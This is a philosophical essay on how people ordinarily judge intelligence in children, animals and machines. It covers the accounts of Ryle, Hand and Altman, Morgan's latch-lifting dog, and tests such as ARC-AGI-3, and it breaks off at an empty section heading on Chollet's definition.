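# How We Ordinarily Judge Intelligence, and What That Means for Defining Machine Intelligence

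## What we do when we call something intelligent

In everyday use, intelligence is a quality that people attribute to one another, to animals and to machines, usually because of behavior they have seen. Psychologists have spent about a century trying to define and measure it, but philosophers have put much less effort into working out what the ordinary word means. Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, found only a few attempts, most of them influenced by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, found the topic almost absent from philosophical work on how people understand each other's minds. This gap matters more now that people argue about whether computer programs are intelligent, because two people who agree on everything a program does can still disagree about whether to call it intelligent if they mean different things by the word.

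In what follows, the *subject* is the person, animal or machine whose intelligence is in question, and the *judge* is whoever assesses it.

### One latch, four subjects

Suppose a door has a simple latch, and lifting the bar opens it. A two-year-old pushes the door, stops, looks at the bar and lifts it. A crow lifts the bar with its beak. An adult lifts it while carrying in the shopping. At the supermarket, a sensor detects the same adult and a motor draws back the latch. A door opens in all four cases, but most people would call the toddler clever and the crow astonishing, say nothing about the adult, and at most call the automatic door convenient.

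Psychologists run versions of this experiment with boxes. *Inhibitory control and problem solving in early childhood* describes a test in which very young children had five minutes to get three treats out of a transparent box, one from each compartment. Every compartment has the same green knob, but only the middle one has a lid that lifts. The other two are drawers that slide out in opposite directions, so a child who got the first treat by lifting has to stop lifting to get the others. In *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use*, Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2011) gave New Caledonian crows and kea, a New Zealand parrot, a box with food inside and four ways to reach it, two of which require tools. Once a bird had mastered one route, they blocked that route to see whether the bird would master another.

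Any account of the word "intelligent" has to explain why we praise the toddler for a movement but not the adult, and why an adult who needed five minutes to work out the bar would look slow when a two-year-old would not. Part of the explanation is that we judge a subject against a *comparison class*, a group such as two-year-olds, crows or adults. "Clever", said of a toddler, usually means clever for a toddler, much as "tall", said of a child, means tall for that age. The class is not always obvious. A judge might compare the crow with other crows, with birds or with animals in general, and the automatic door has no settled class. A comparison can also be unfair even when the subjects share a task. Auersperg and von Bayern's team warned that species differ in body and inherited habits as well as in cognition, so a bird may do better at a box for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

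We also judge intelligence in degrees. Linguists and philosophers call a word *gradable* if it can apply to a greater or lesser degree, as "intelligent" does when we call people very intelligent, fairly intelligent, or more intelligent than their brothers. Hand compares it in this respect with "ambitious" and "generous". But a gradable word does not necessarily put every subject on one scale. A judge may rank toddlers against toddlers and crows against crows without knowing how to rank a toddler against a crow. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, faced this difficulty when designing a survey of researchers. Some writers, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, place intelligence on a spectrum, while others, such as the primatologist Frans de Waal, hold that different kinds of cognition need not form a hierarchy.

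Our judgment of a subject's intelligence depends mostly on how it copes when circumstances change. We think a crow more intelligent if it responds to a blocked door by trying the next one than if it keeps pulling at the same door. Speed and the use of new information also seem to count. In *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013) gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a box secured by five interlocking devices. One bird opened it without seeing a demonstration, and with all five locks in place from the start, within five sessions of up to twenty minutes each. Five others succeeded after watching another bird or being introduced to the locks gradually. When the experimenters then reordered the locks or disabled some of them, most of the birds adjusted what they did. Nearly everyone would rate the unaided bird's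 success above the others', and would be more impressed by the adjustments than by a repeat of the old sequence.

Finally, people can withdraw a judgment of intelligence when they learn how the act came about. In the best-known case, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a fox-terrier pup, Tony, who would put his head under the latch of the garden gate, lift it, and wait for the gate to swing open. A passer-by would have supposed that Tony understood the latch, but Morgan had watched the trick develop from the start. *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* describes how Tony ran along a low wall, poking his head between the railings to look at the road, and after three or four minutes happened to poke it out beneath the latch. He had already pulled back and begun looking out elsewhere when he noticed the gate moving. It took him about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks to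 learn to walk straight to the right place.

Knowing this, Morgan refused to call the act rational, a word he reserved for conduct guided by an understanding of why the means leads to the end. He still called it intelligent, because the dog had learned from experience. A staghound that one of his students observed is harder to call intelligent, because it learned very little. When shut out of its yard, it scratched all over the door until a paw struck the handle, and after three years its aim had not improved. A visitor who saw only the gate or door open might have praised both dogs equally. Morgan returned to Tony's gate years later in *The Animal Mind* and concluded that a single observation, however careful, is not enough to interpret what an animal has done.

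### Criteria

A *criterion* is a feature that counts towards applying a word because of what the word means, and not merely because experience links the two. Flexibility, speed and the ability to handle something new are criteria for intelligence. Someone who thought that adjusting to an unexpected obstacle had no bearing on intelligence would probably have misunderstood the word. Owning a lot of books may well go with intelligence, but it isn't a criterion, because a person could deny that link and still understand the word.

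Altman, in *The Concept of Intelligence*, treats criteria for intelligence as looser than a definition, which ties "bachelor" to "unmarried" without exception, but tighter than a regularity discovered by observation. So an intelligent act can lack one criterion and meet another. Altman's positive criteria include flexibility and the transfer of old routines to new tasks. He also lists contrasts: an act counts as intelligent when the judge can rule out chance, reflex, tropism (an automatic turning towards or away from a stimulus), habit and instinct.

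The contrasts help explain why we withdraw the judgment that an act was intelligent. We would do so, for example, if we learned that the crow had lifted the bar by accident while preening. The contrasts fit Tony less well. By the fourth week, lifting the latch was clearly a habit for him, so Altman's list seems to exclude it, yet Morgan called the same trick typically intelligent. This is probably because Altman's list applies to a particular performance, while Morgan was thinking of the learning that produced it.

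### Acts and agents

Calling an act intelligent is therefore a different judgement from calling whoever did it intelligent, and either can be true without the other. Intelligent people make stupid decisions, for example, and Tony the dog first lifted the latch by pure luck, however bright he was.

Philosophers disagree about whether judgements of acts or judgements of people come first. Altman starts from the adverb "intelligently". He says that most everyday talk of intelligence concerns how somebody did something, and that to call a person intelligent is to say that they tend to do things that way. Ryle, as Curry reports him, thought that to call an act clever is already to describe the agent, since it credits the agent with a standing disposition to think and act correctly. The two judgements are easy to confuse, as in the phrase "an intelligent footballer". Hand points out that it can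 mean an intelligent person who happens to play football, or someone who plays football intelligently. He denies that it ever means simply a good footballer.

To judge the act, we need to know what happened and how it came about, whereas judging the agent requires a pattern of behaviour. Hand asks for consistent behaviour over a significant period, with no sign of an elaborate deception. Inferring from one impressive act that an agent is intelligent means guessing how it will behave in future. That guess is riskier for an unfamiliar kind of subject, because we know less about what else usually accompanies such an act.

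It is sometimes unclear whose act we are judging. Morgan described sheepdog competitions in the north of England, where a dog drives three sheep round a course on six or eight whistled signals. He noticed that the other shepherds mostly criticised the master's judgement, and blamed the dog only for plain failures to obey. Morgan took the plan to be the master's, though he later thought he had gone too far in implying that the dog had no plan of its own, and preferred to say that the dog's plan had to be subordinate. People judge the automatic door in a similar way. It opens at the right moment hundreds of times a day, and people who admire the arrangement admire the engineer.

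### Standards that move with the subject, and standards that move with the judge

We judge the toddler and the adult differently for the same movement. This can make intelligence seem "relative" or "in the eye of the beholder", but those are separate ideas. A standard is *subject-relative* if it depends on what kind of thing is being judged, and *judge-relative* if it depends on who is judging and what that judge values.

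A standard can be relative to the subject being judged or to the person judging. Whether a girl is tall for a five-year-old depends on the heights of other five-year-olds, so the standard is subject-relative, but any two people with a tape measure and a table of heights should reach the same answer. Whether a dish is delicious seems to depend on who is eating, which would make that standard judge-relative. We can test for each kind of relativity by changing either the subject or the judge and keeping the other fixed. If a judge's verdict changes when the subject is an adult instead of a toddler, that suggests a subject-relative standard. If two judges disagree about the same subject even when they agree on all the facts and on the comparison class, that suggests a judge-relative one.

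A passage that Morgan quotes from his contemporary L. T. Hobhouse contains both kinds of change. A horse learns to lift a latch, and people say that it has merely found out how. A man shows a child how the bar comes out of the catch, and people say that he reasons. Here the subject being judged has changed. Then a physicist objects that the man knows nothing about it unless he sees the principle of the lever, and a metaphysician makes a similar complaint about the physicist. The man has done nothing new, but the new judge applies a stricter standard. Hobhouse wanted to show that reasoning differs from simpler mental work only in degree, but the use of "intelligent" shifts in the same way.

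This distinction determines whether judges who disagree can both be right. Suppose two judges agree to compare a child with others her age but disagree about whether she is intelligent. At least one of them is mistaken if the standard is only subject-relative, but both may be right if it is judge-relative. Curry takes the latter view of a child in Usenge, Kenya, whose uncle calls her smart while an American teacher does not. A standard can also be relative in both ways, as when a judge applies personal values but allows for the subject's age or species. It is relative in neither way if the same measure applies to every subject, whoever the judge is.

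### Ordinary and technical senses

The *ordinary sense* of a word is what competent speakers mean by it in everyday use. A *technical sense* is one fixed for the purposes of a theory. Hand argues that nearly all psychologists' definitions of intelligence are technical. He tests a definition by substituting it for the word in common opinions and checking whether they still make sense. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests of intelligence test. Many people think that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence, but on Boring's definition that opinion means that the tests fail to test what they test, which is a contradiction. Cyril Burt included "innate" in his definition, which makes nonsense of the view that upbringing accounts for some of the differences in intelligence between people. Both opinions may be false, but they make sense as ordinarily understood,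 so neither definition gives the ordinary meaning.

Hand's test shows that Boring and Burt did not report what speakers mean by "intelligence", but they could still be right about what intelligence is. Similarly, a person could once doubt that water is H₂O without talking nonsense, even though water is H₂O. A scientist may reply that Boring and Burt cared only about what intelligence is.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to start from ordinary usage. He wrote that if the meaning of "think" lies in how people commonly use the word, then the question whether machines can think seems to call for a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which is absurd. He is right that a poll cannot settle whether a machine thinks, but researchers can also study what people count for and against such a verdict. The survey by Højer and colleagues, conducted in late 2024 and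 January 2025, did some of both. Of 303 researchers, 86 per cent chose generalisation (coping with new types of data and situations) as relevant to their use of "intelligence", and about 83 per cent each chose adaptability and reasoning. Only 29 per cent agreed that current systems, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that run on large language models trained on large amounts of text, were intelligent. That figure is now dated. The agreement on criteria is better evidence about the concept, though the respondents were all researchers and chose from a prepared list. Many other volunteers gave up after the opening questions about themselves, which the surveyors took as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". This difficulty need not be a defect in the word, since people use many words well without being able to define them.

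Hand defends everyday words by citing the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who thought that the distinctions in common speech have survived because generations found them worth drawing. Austin made this claim about ordinary practical matters. Judging the intelligence of children and dogs is such a matter, but judging that of talking machines has become one only recently, so the defence is weaker for machines.

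Technical definitions of intelligence also depend on the ordinary concept. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that science may replace an everyday concept with a more exact one, as zoologists replaced a loose notion of fish that included whales. The new concept must still be usable in most cases where the old one was. Chen's example of a failed replacement is defining intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and easy to test but has nothing to do with intelligence. Science also shapes everyday talk about minds, as Curry (2025) examines in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*. For example, a politician may dismiss a rival as "low IQ", usually without having seen a test score.

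### Four accounts

Four competing accounts of intelligence could explain these judgements. Ryle thinks being intelligent means doing some activity well, whether boxing, surgery or selling. Hand thinks it means having an aptitude for activities that depend on theorising, so that one learns them easily. Theorising here includes planning, explaining and arguing. Curry thinks it means being better than others at solving the intellectual problems that whoever is judging thinks worth solving. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a single quantity that any agent has to some degree.

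The accounts disagree about whether the standard is relative to the subject, the judge, both or neither, and about whether the degrees form one scale, on which the toddler and the crow both have a place, or as many scales as there are activities. Hand and Ryle differ on whether speed matters. Hand's criterion is ease of learning, which shows largely in how fast somebody learns, whereas Ryle's boxer is clever or not according to how he fights, however long he took to learn. Another dispute is about what makes a situation new, since a latch may be new to a particular crow and still open with a movement that every crow inherits. Finally, the accounts differ on whether performance is enough. If an automatic door could handle every latch that the toddler can, including ones its makers never foresaw, some judges would call it intelligent, and others would first ask what was going on inside.

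## Intelligence as a way of acting

We say that somebody packed a car intelligently, or answered a hostile question intelligently, though packing and answering have little in common. The adverb describes how the person did it. Altman's view that the adverb comes first helps explain how easily people judge one another. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, began from the fact that teachers, magistrates, employers and enemies settle questions about other people's intellects every day, and know how to correct their mistakes. They could hardly do so if intelligence were an event that no onlooker could observe.

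### The regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argues that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rules for them. A wit can make good jokes and spot bad ones without a recipe, and people avoided fallacies long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. Ryle was objecting to what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent because the agent first silently considers a rule or plan and then carries it out, as if a chef had to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook.

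A defender of the legend could reply that the wit considers the rules too quickly to notice. Ryle's main argument works even against this reply:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if an earlier, separate act of considering what to do has guided it.
2. Considering what to do is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering cannot make an act intelligent, so the earlier act must have been intelligent too.
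4. By the first step, that earlier act needs another one before it, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently. Since people do, the first step must be false.

To show how the trouble arises, Ryle imagines a hero about to rescue a drowning man. The hero knows thousands of maxims and has to think of one that bears on drowning. If a cooking recipe comes to mind instead, his thinking is silly. Once he finds a suitable maxim, he must still apply it, and no general maxim covers every detail of the case. A soldier may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general.

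The third step is the easiest to resist. Someone could say that the right maxim just comes to mind, without any considering. This would stop the regress, but it would concede most of Ryle's point, because something would then be picking out what is relevant without first consulting a rule. The argument allows that planning can be useful. Ryle agrees that chess players often plan their moves, and that they may do so shrewdly. But people can plan shrewdly and still perform stupidly, so he judges a boxer's cleverness by how the boxer fights.

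According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle, like Wittgenstein, wanted to give rules a proper but modest place. He describes a boy who learns the rules of chess by heart, soon follows them without thinking of them, and may eventually forget how to state them. The boy still knows how to play, because he makes the permitted moves and protests when his opponent cheats.

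### Skill, drill and training

A clever act and a stupid one can look the same. Ryle's clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment and without hurting himself. The audience admires the tumbling, not some hidden planning in his head. What makes the act clever is the clown's skill, which is a *disposition*, like the brittleness of glass, rather than an event that a camera could record separately. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break if something struck it, even if nothing ever does.

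People can test for a disposition by looking beyond a single act. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye by skill can hit it again, or come close, when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can tell his neighbour how much to allow for the wind. Suppose instead that a drunk at a chessboard makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he could not explain the move, and he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same position.

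Reliable success alone does not make something intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but we call neither intelligent. According to Ryle, this is because "to be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". His criteria are standards for doing something well. Someone who applies them is trying to get things right, and so is ready to correct lapses, build on successes and learn from others' examples.

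This is also how he separates habits from intelligent capacities. Drill produces habits by repetition. A recruit practises sloping arms until he could do it in his sleep, and each performance is a copy of the last. Training includes some drill, but it also develops the pupil's own judgement through criticism and example, so that each performance changes the next. Soldiers learn to read maps through this kind of training. An adult walks along a pavement by habit, whereas a mountaineer crossing icy rocks on a dark and windy night makes tests, saves effort and keeps any new trick that works, teaching himself to walk on ice as he goes. This fits our reactions to the latch, since the adult with the shopping lifts the bar by habit while the toddler is still finding out how to do it.

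The philosopher Peter Geach thought that appealing to dispositions explains too little. He said a physicist would lose patience with anyone who held that a magnet differs from other iron only in how it would behave under certain conditions, and would look for an actual difference in the metal. Altman answers on Ryle's behalf that a disposition can have a physical explanation, as when the molecular structure of glass makes it brittle. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open whether the explanation should affect our judgement of intelligence. It might, for example, in the case of Ned Block's imaginary machine, which gives intelligent-looking replies only by looking them all up in a stored list.

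### Altman's revision

Altman (1978), in *The Concept of Intelligence in Ordinary Language*, accepts much of this but denies that intelligence is a kind of know-how. He argues that people can exercise an ability unintelligently, and can act intelligently where they lack ability. He takes two cases from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In one, an adult plays chess with a sick child to keep the child happy, but uses all his skill to win again and again. His behaviour is stupid even though he plays well. In the other, a man flatters a powerful Vice-Chancellor who notoriously distrusts flattery. The man looks foolish until we learn that he wanted to antagonise the Vice-Chancellor.

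These cases don't quite refute Ryle, who could reply that the adult knows how to play chess but not how to comfort a child, and that the flatterer knows how to annoy people. Once we know what someone is trying to do, we can usually find an ability, or the lack of one, that matches our verdict. But the cases do show that the verdict depends on the agent's purpose, not only on skill at the activity we happen to be watching. Hand makes a related objection when he denies that an intelligent footballer is simply a good one.

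Ryle wrote that an intelligent performance has a special "procedure or manner", so he and Altman agree on more than Altman's criticism suggests. Their larger disagreement is about whether anyone can say what that manner consists of. Ryle noticed that a baker bakes, whereas a grocer weighs sugar, wraps butter and does many other things, none of which is "grocing". He thought "intelligent" was like "grocer", and that intelligence could take an unlimited variety of forms. Altman replies that Ryle should have looked at adverbs instead of verbs. People can reason, argue or plan logically, and the list of verbs might be endless, but doing these things logically may still consist of a few features, such as drawing valid inferences.

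Altman tests for such features by checking for redundancy. "Logically" adds information in "Aristotle reasons logically" but is redundant in "Aristotle draws valid inferences logically". If "intelligently" works the same way, a short list of features could cover an unlimited range of acts. But it is less obvious that "intelligently" does work this way. "She changed her plan when the road was closed, and did so intelligently" is not redundant, because she might have changed to a worse plan. The sentence becomes redundant only if we add that the change was sensible, and "sensible" is already very close in meaning to "intelligent".

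### Five positive criteria

Altman lists five features of intelligent action. He names them briefly in his conference paper and explains them in his dissertation.

*Self-corrective flexibility* means noticing that a situation is unusual and adjusting a learned routine to suit it. For example, a cook who usually boils pasta for ten minutes tries a piece after seven because this brand is thinner.

*Inventive flexibility* means making up a new routine when circumstances have changed radically. For example, a camper who has left the tent pegs at home might tie the ropes to heavy stones.

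*Multiplexity of routines* means having several ways to reach the same goal. For example, a commuter takes the train to work, the bus during a train strike, and a bicycle when the roads are jammed.

*Transfer of acquired routines* means applying an old solution to a new problem. For example, a child who has learned to stand on a stool to reach the biscuits fetches the stool to reach a light switch.

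The last criterion is *a sudden change in the learning curve*, or, "less technically", *probable success*. A father struggles for ten minutes with a folding pushchair, sees how the catch works, and never fumbles with it again. Some psychologists would call this insight and describe it as a feeling of suddenly seeing the answer. Altman points out that this feeling can be deceptive, so he counts only the improvement in performance.

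### Holloway and the contrasts

Altman developed his list of contrasts from the work of John Holloway, who had extended Ryle's analysis. Holloway argued that calling a success lucky means something only if there is another way to succeed. In experiments by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, a chicken behind a wire screen fluttered about until it happened to get round to the food, whereas a dog seemed to take in the situation at a glance and ran straight round. We need a word such as "intelligent" to distinguish the dog's success from the chicken's.

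According to Holloway, we confirm that a success was intelligent by finding that it is an instance of a general competence to solve problems of that kind, including new ones. If somebody doubts that the other successes showing this competence were intelligent, we must point to more successes, and eventually back to the first. Holloway admitted that this was circular but did not think it mattered, because he wanted only to rule out luck and blind routine. A long run of successes with varied problems does make both less likely.

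Altman objects that a pocket calculator would pass. It solves many different sums, and not by luck or blind habit, but he thinks it is obviously not intelligent. Holloway also looked for other signs, such as being able to explain or teach a method. Altman objects that these exclude too much. He describes a Welsh farmer who is excellent at gathering mushrooms. Asked how he tells them apart, the farmer says that the edible ones are the large, dark beauties and the poisonous ones are the large, dark nasty ones. The farmer cannot teach anyone, but he picks mushrooms intelligently.

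So Altman drops the general competence and keeps the contrasts, with an example of each:

| Explanation | Altman's example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A chicken goes straight round a screen to food | On the next attempt it flutters about aimlessly |
| Reflex | A dog turns in circles before lying down, as if to flatten grass | It does the same on a bare floor |
| Tropism | A moth flies towards light | It flies into a flame |
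| Habit | A chicken has learned where to find food | It keeps going there long after the food has gone |
| Instinct | A caterpillar spins a cocoon | If someone removes the half-finished cocoon, it spins only the remaining half, which is useless |

In all of these except chance, the behaviour continues when it no longer serves its purpose. A well-known example of this is the digger wasp, which will repeat the same inspection of its burrow dozens of times.

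### Testing the scheme

Altman puts both lists into symbols. The contrast formula reads "If I, then—(C v R v T v H v N)", where I stands for intelligence, v means "or", and the other letters stand for the five explanations in the table. He also states the converse. The formula is easy to misread because he uses a dash for "not" without marking its scope any further than by the brackets. If we took the dash for punctuation, every intelligent act would be an accident, a reflex, a tropism, a habit or an instinct, which is the opposite of what he means. If it applied only to chance, a reflex would satisfy the formula. It must therefore apply to everything in the brackets:

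I if and only if not (C or R or T or H or N)

In other words, an act is intelligent if and only if it is none of the five. The positive formula has no "not" and joins the five positive criteria with "or", so an act is intelligent if and only if it meets at least one of them.

Meeting one criterion cannot be enough for intelligence if "probable success" is among the criteria, because Ryle's clock succeeds at nearly every tick and would count as intelligent. Altman cannot want this conclusion, since he insists elsewhere that intelligence depends on how a result came about. We should therefore read the fifth criterion as requiring the sudden improvement, which the clock never shows.

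A thermostat is a harder case. It turns the heating on when a room falls below, say, 19 degrees and off when the room is warm again. Altman's criterion requires a correction to the routine, and the thermostat's routine never changes, even though its response to an open window looks like self-correction. But if the thermostat also controls an air conditioner, it has two routines for one constant goal. It then seems to have multiplexity, and by the positive formula that makes its operation intelligent.

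The five contrasts do not clearly exclude a thermostat either. It does not work by chance, and reflexes, tropisms, habits and instincts belong to living things. Altman suggests that these last four might all reduce to *automatism*, and a thermostat is automatic. But if we add automatism to the contrasts, the two formulas contradict each other, because the thermostat's operation is intelligent by one and unintelligent by the other.

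The best solution is to read "if" in the formulas as "normally, if", since Altman himself says that his criteria are weaker than a definition. Meeting a positive criterion is then a reason to call an act intelligent, and learning that the act was automatic is a reason to withdraw that judgement. This is close to how people judge in practice. It also helps with the case of Morgan's dog Tony, whose latch trick had become a habit. Holloway, as Altman reports him, distinguished blind habits from habits that adjust to circumstances, and only blind habits need to count against intelligence.

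But much now depends on what "automatic" means. Altman's account of reflexes and instincts suggests that a response is automatic if it goes ahead inflexibly, even when it is useless or harmful. If that is all the word means, a thermostat that learned when a household got up and changed its own timetable to match would, to that extent, no longer be automatic. Some people would accept that it was very slightly intelligent. The formulas cannot express degrees of intelligence because they give only a yes or a no, and Ryle argued in 1974 against asking how much intelligence somebody has.

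Altman seems to want "automatic" to mean more than inflexible. He discusses a draughts program, described by Arthur Samuel in 1959, that learned in eight to ten hours of practice to play better than the person who wrote it. The program changed its play in the light of past results, as Ryle's trained soldier does, but Altman thinks its learning was too much like trial and error to count as intelligent. He also requires any machine to meet all of the positive criteria, though a person need meet only some. He admits that logic does not require this higher standard, and attributes it to people's reluctance to apply the word "intelligent" to anything that is not alive. That may well describe how people judge, but the concession is awkward for him, because if "intelligently" describes how something is done, a machine that does it in the same way as a person should not have to meet a higher standard.

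## Intelligence as ease of learning

Suppose two pupils, Maya and Oliver, both score 80 per cent in an algebra exam. Maya learned algebra in a fortnight from a textbook, while Oliver needed two years and a private tutor. They now do algebra equally well, but most people who knew this would call Maya more intelligent. Hand bases his account on judgements like this. He thinks intelligence is a matter of how easily people learn to do things well, and that Ryle was wrong to consider only how well they do them.

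### Hand's case against competence

A *competence* is a present ability to do something well. Hand takes Ryle to mean that an intelligent person is someone competent at some activity, and raises three objections to this view.

If somebody tells us that Maya is competent, we can always ask what she is competent at, but if they tell us she is intelligent, it would be odd to ask what she is intelligent at. Someone who calls his daughter intelligent usually has no particular activity in mind, and Hand says he would suspect that anyone who asked him to name one had misunderstood him.

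Competence is also neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. Oliver's skill at algebra is not enough to show that he is intelligent, because we would want to know how he acquired it. Competence is not necessary because we often judge people by their first attempts. A child just starting calculus may show extraordinary intelligence before she properly understands it.

Finally, never having learned chess does not make someone stupid, or even a stupid chess player. If being intelligent meant having a competence, being stupid would mean lacking one, and every beginner would be stupid.

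The philosopher John White tried to defend Ryle's approach by giving "intelligence" three senses: an innate capacity to acquire abilities, an ability already learned, and the successful use of an ability on some occasion. Hand replies that everybody has the innate capacity, so it can't explain why one person is more intelligent than another. White also treats stupidity as a lapse, as when a tired person forgets what he knows, and so has to dismiss ordinary talk of stupid people as confused.

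Gingell (2007), in *The concept of intelligence: a reply to Michael Hand*, objects that Ryle never equated intelligence with competence. He is right, since Ryle held that a clock is not intelligent, however well it keeps time. But Hand's first objection still applies to Ryle, who thought we should ask what somebody is intelligent at. Gingell defends Ryle with Ryle's example of an ingenious punster who is a silly driver. He adds that anyone who calls a woman intelligent, without saying at what, can support the claim only by pointing to particular things she does intelligently, and he concludes that talk of particular activities is more basic.

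This conclusion doesn't follow. Our evidence that someone is generous also comes from particular gifts, but we don't think of generosity as a separate trait for each kind of gift. Studying how people talk can't settle whether those who learn one thing easily tend to learn others easily.

### An aptitude for theorising

An *aptitude* is the ease with which somebody acquires a competence. In Hand's example, a boy called Tim has an aptitude for football if he learns the skills relatively easily, and this usually shows long before he plays well. People without the aptitude can often become just as good, but they have to work harder. Some aptitudes cover several related activities. Playing the piano well does not enable anyone to play the flute, but a musical person makes rapid progress on either.

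According to Hand, intelligence is a general aptitude of this kind for *theory-intensive* activities, which centre on producing, evaluating and applying theories. He uses "theory" broadly enough to include plans, strategies, algorithms, rules, excuses, anecdotes, hypotheses and proofs. Nearly every activity involves some theorising, but mathematics, chess and medicine involve far more than some sports or routine factory jobs. A person who learns mathematics, chess and medicine easily is intelligent, just as a person who learns several instruments easily is musical.

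Hand says that intelligent people learn theory-intensive activities easily. Gingell objects that people can theorise stupidly, so theorising can't be what intelligence is. This is a good objection to the view that to theorise is to be intelligent, but Hand doesn't say that, and his claim is compatible with people often theorising stupidly.

Hand accepts that not everybody has a place on the scale. Someone with a talent for history and none for mathematics is neither highly intelligent nor unintelligent, and "moderately intelligent" would be misleading too. His evidence that general aptitude exists is that anyone who has been to school will have noticed that some pupils take easily to every theory-heavy subject. He thinks that knowing who they are helps teachers pace their lessons and notice when something has gone wrong, for example when a quick pupil suddenly can't follow.

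This is weak evidence, because teachers may see what they expect to see. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, argues that a teacher's view of who is intelligent is likely to reflect the teacher's prejudices, and she recommends that schools drop the concept and measure competence instead. She objects to using the word in schools, so Hand could still be right about what it means. But her objection makes it more important to know whether anyone can measure aptitude without relying on a teacher's impression.

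### Can a test measure it?

Hand thinks that a one-off test cannot show how easily someone learns. An exam shows what level a pupil has reached, but not how hard it was to get there, which is what we need to know if intelligence is an aptitude. He concludes that intelligence tests cannot possibly measure intelligence, and that only someone who follows a person's learning over time can judge it.

A test of what people know at one moment can sometimes show how easily they learn. Ease of learning is a relation between the level people reach and what it took them to reach it, so an examiner who already knows what it took may need to measure only the level. If twenty pupils who know no Turkish attend the same ten lessons and do no work at home, an exam on the last day ranks them by how much they got out of the lessons.

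Real pupils rarely start with the same experience, which makes ordinary intelligence tests hard to interpret. Gatley describes a 1979 study by the psychologist Robert Serpell in which English children did better than Zambian children on a pen-and-paper test. The Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to, and the two groups did equally well with clay, which was unfamiliar to both. Someone who saw only the pen-and-paper results might have mistaken familiarity with pens for intelligence.

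The learning can also take place during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of short puzzle games for people and AI systems, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the players the rules or even the aim. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial and is so easy that random moves sometimes win it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many moves a player needs the first time it plays the game, compared with the number of moves people need.

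Hand's argument does not apply to a test like this, because its examiners record the learning itself as well as the player's final level. But he could fairly ask whether learning a puzzle game, which takes a person twenty minutes at most, tells us much about learning medicine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Testers could reduce this problem by using more varied tasks over a longer period, which would make measurement expensive but still possible.

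It is also doubtful that counting moves is the same as measuring ease of learning, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the same project, equates the two. A player might need few moves because it has practised on similar games. To prevent this, the designers avoid resemblances to existing games and leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", but they believe AI systems' training on similar puzzles has already weakened their earlier tests. A player might also need few moves because it thinks for a long time before each one, and the designers do not count thinking.

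### Footballers, dogs and finished experts

Suppose a midfielder notices that a defender is tiring and starts passing to the defender's side of the pitch. Spectators would call this intelligent without asking how quickly the midfielder learned the game or whether he was good at school. Hand can say that a general quality of mind shows in how he plays, as generosity might. Gingell replies that some intelligent footballers are good at football and not much else.

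Hand could also answer that changing the direction of attack is a strategy, and he counts strategies as theories. He could reply similarly to Gingell's other example, the intelligent conversationalist who has no theory of conversation. She probably tells anecdotes and gives reasons, and Hand counts both as theories. But if football and conversation are theory-intensive, it is hard to say which activities are not, and the claim that intelligence is specifically an aptitude for theorising loses most of its content.

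Animals are a more serious difficulty. Morgan's dog Tony learned to open a gate, but nothing suggests that he had a theory of latches, even in Hand's broad sense. Hand might reply that he is analysing what we say about people, but we seem to use "clever" in a related sense when we apply it to dogs. We could solve this by defining intelligence as ease of learning, without requiring that what is learned be a theory. Tony would then have some intelligence, and the staghound, which hardly improved, would have less.

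This wider account would still leave out a subject that can no longer learn. It does cover an expert who has merely stopped studying, since Hand counts people who would learn new skills easily if they tried. But a retired doctor with a memory disorder might be unable to retain anything new and still work out what is wrong with a patient whose symptoms baffle her former colleagues. Most people would call her intelligent, and they would mean that she is intelligent now, not just that she must have been a quick student.

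Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, makes a similar point about machines. He imagines a language model that cannot learn, because its internal settings are fixed, but consistently solves a certain kind of problem. Ng would call it intelligent in that domain. He distinguishes a subject's *synchronic* capability, what it can do at a given time, from its *diachronic* capability, how well it can move on to new things. Hand's account concerns only diachronic capability. Ng's example is less convincing than the doctor, because he also counts a system as intelligent if it has memorised all its answers. The doctor has to deal with a case she has never met, and we may be impressed because she copes with it, whether or not she remembers it the next day.

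### Chollet's definition

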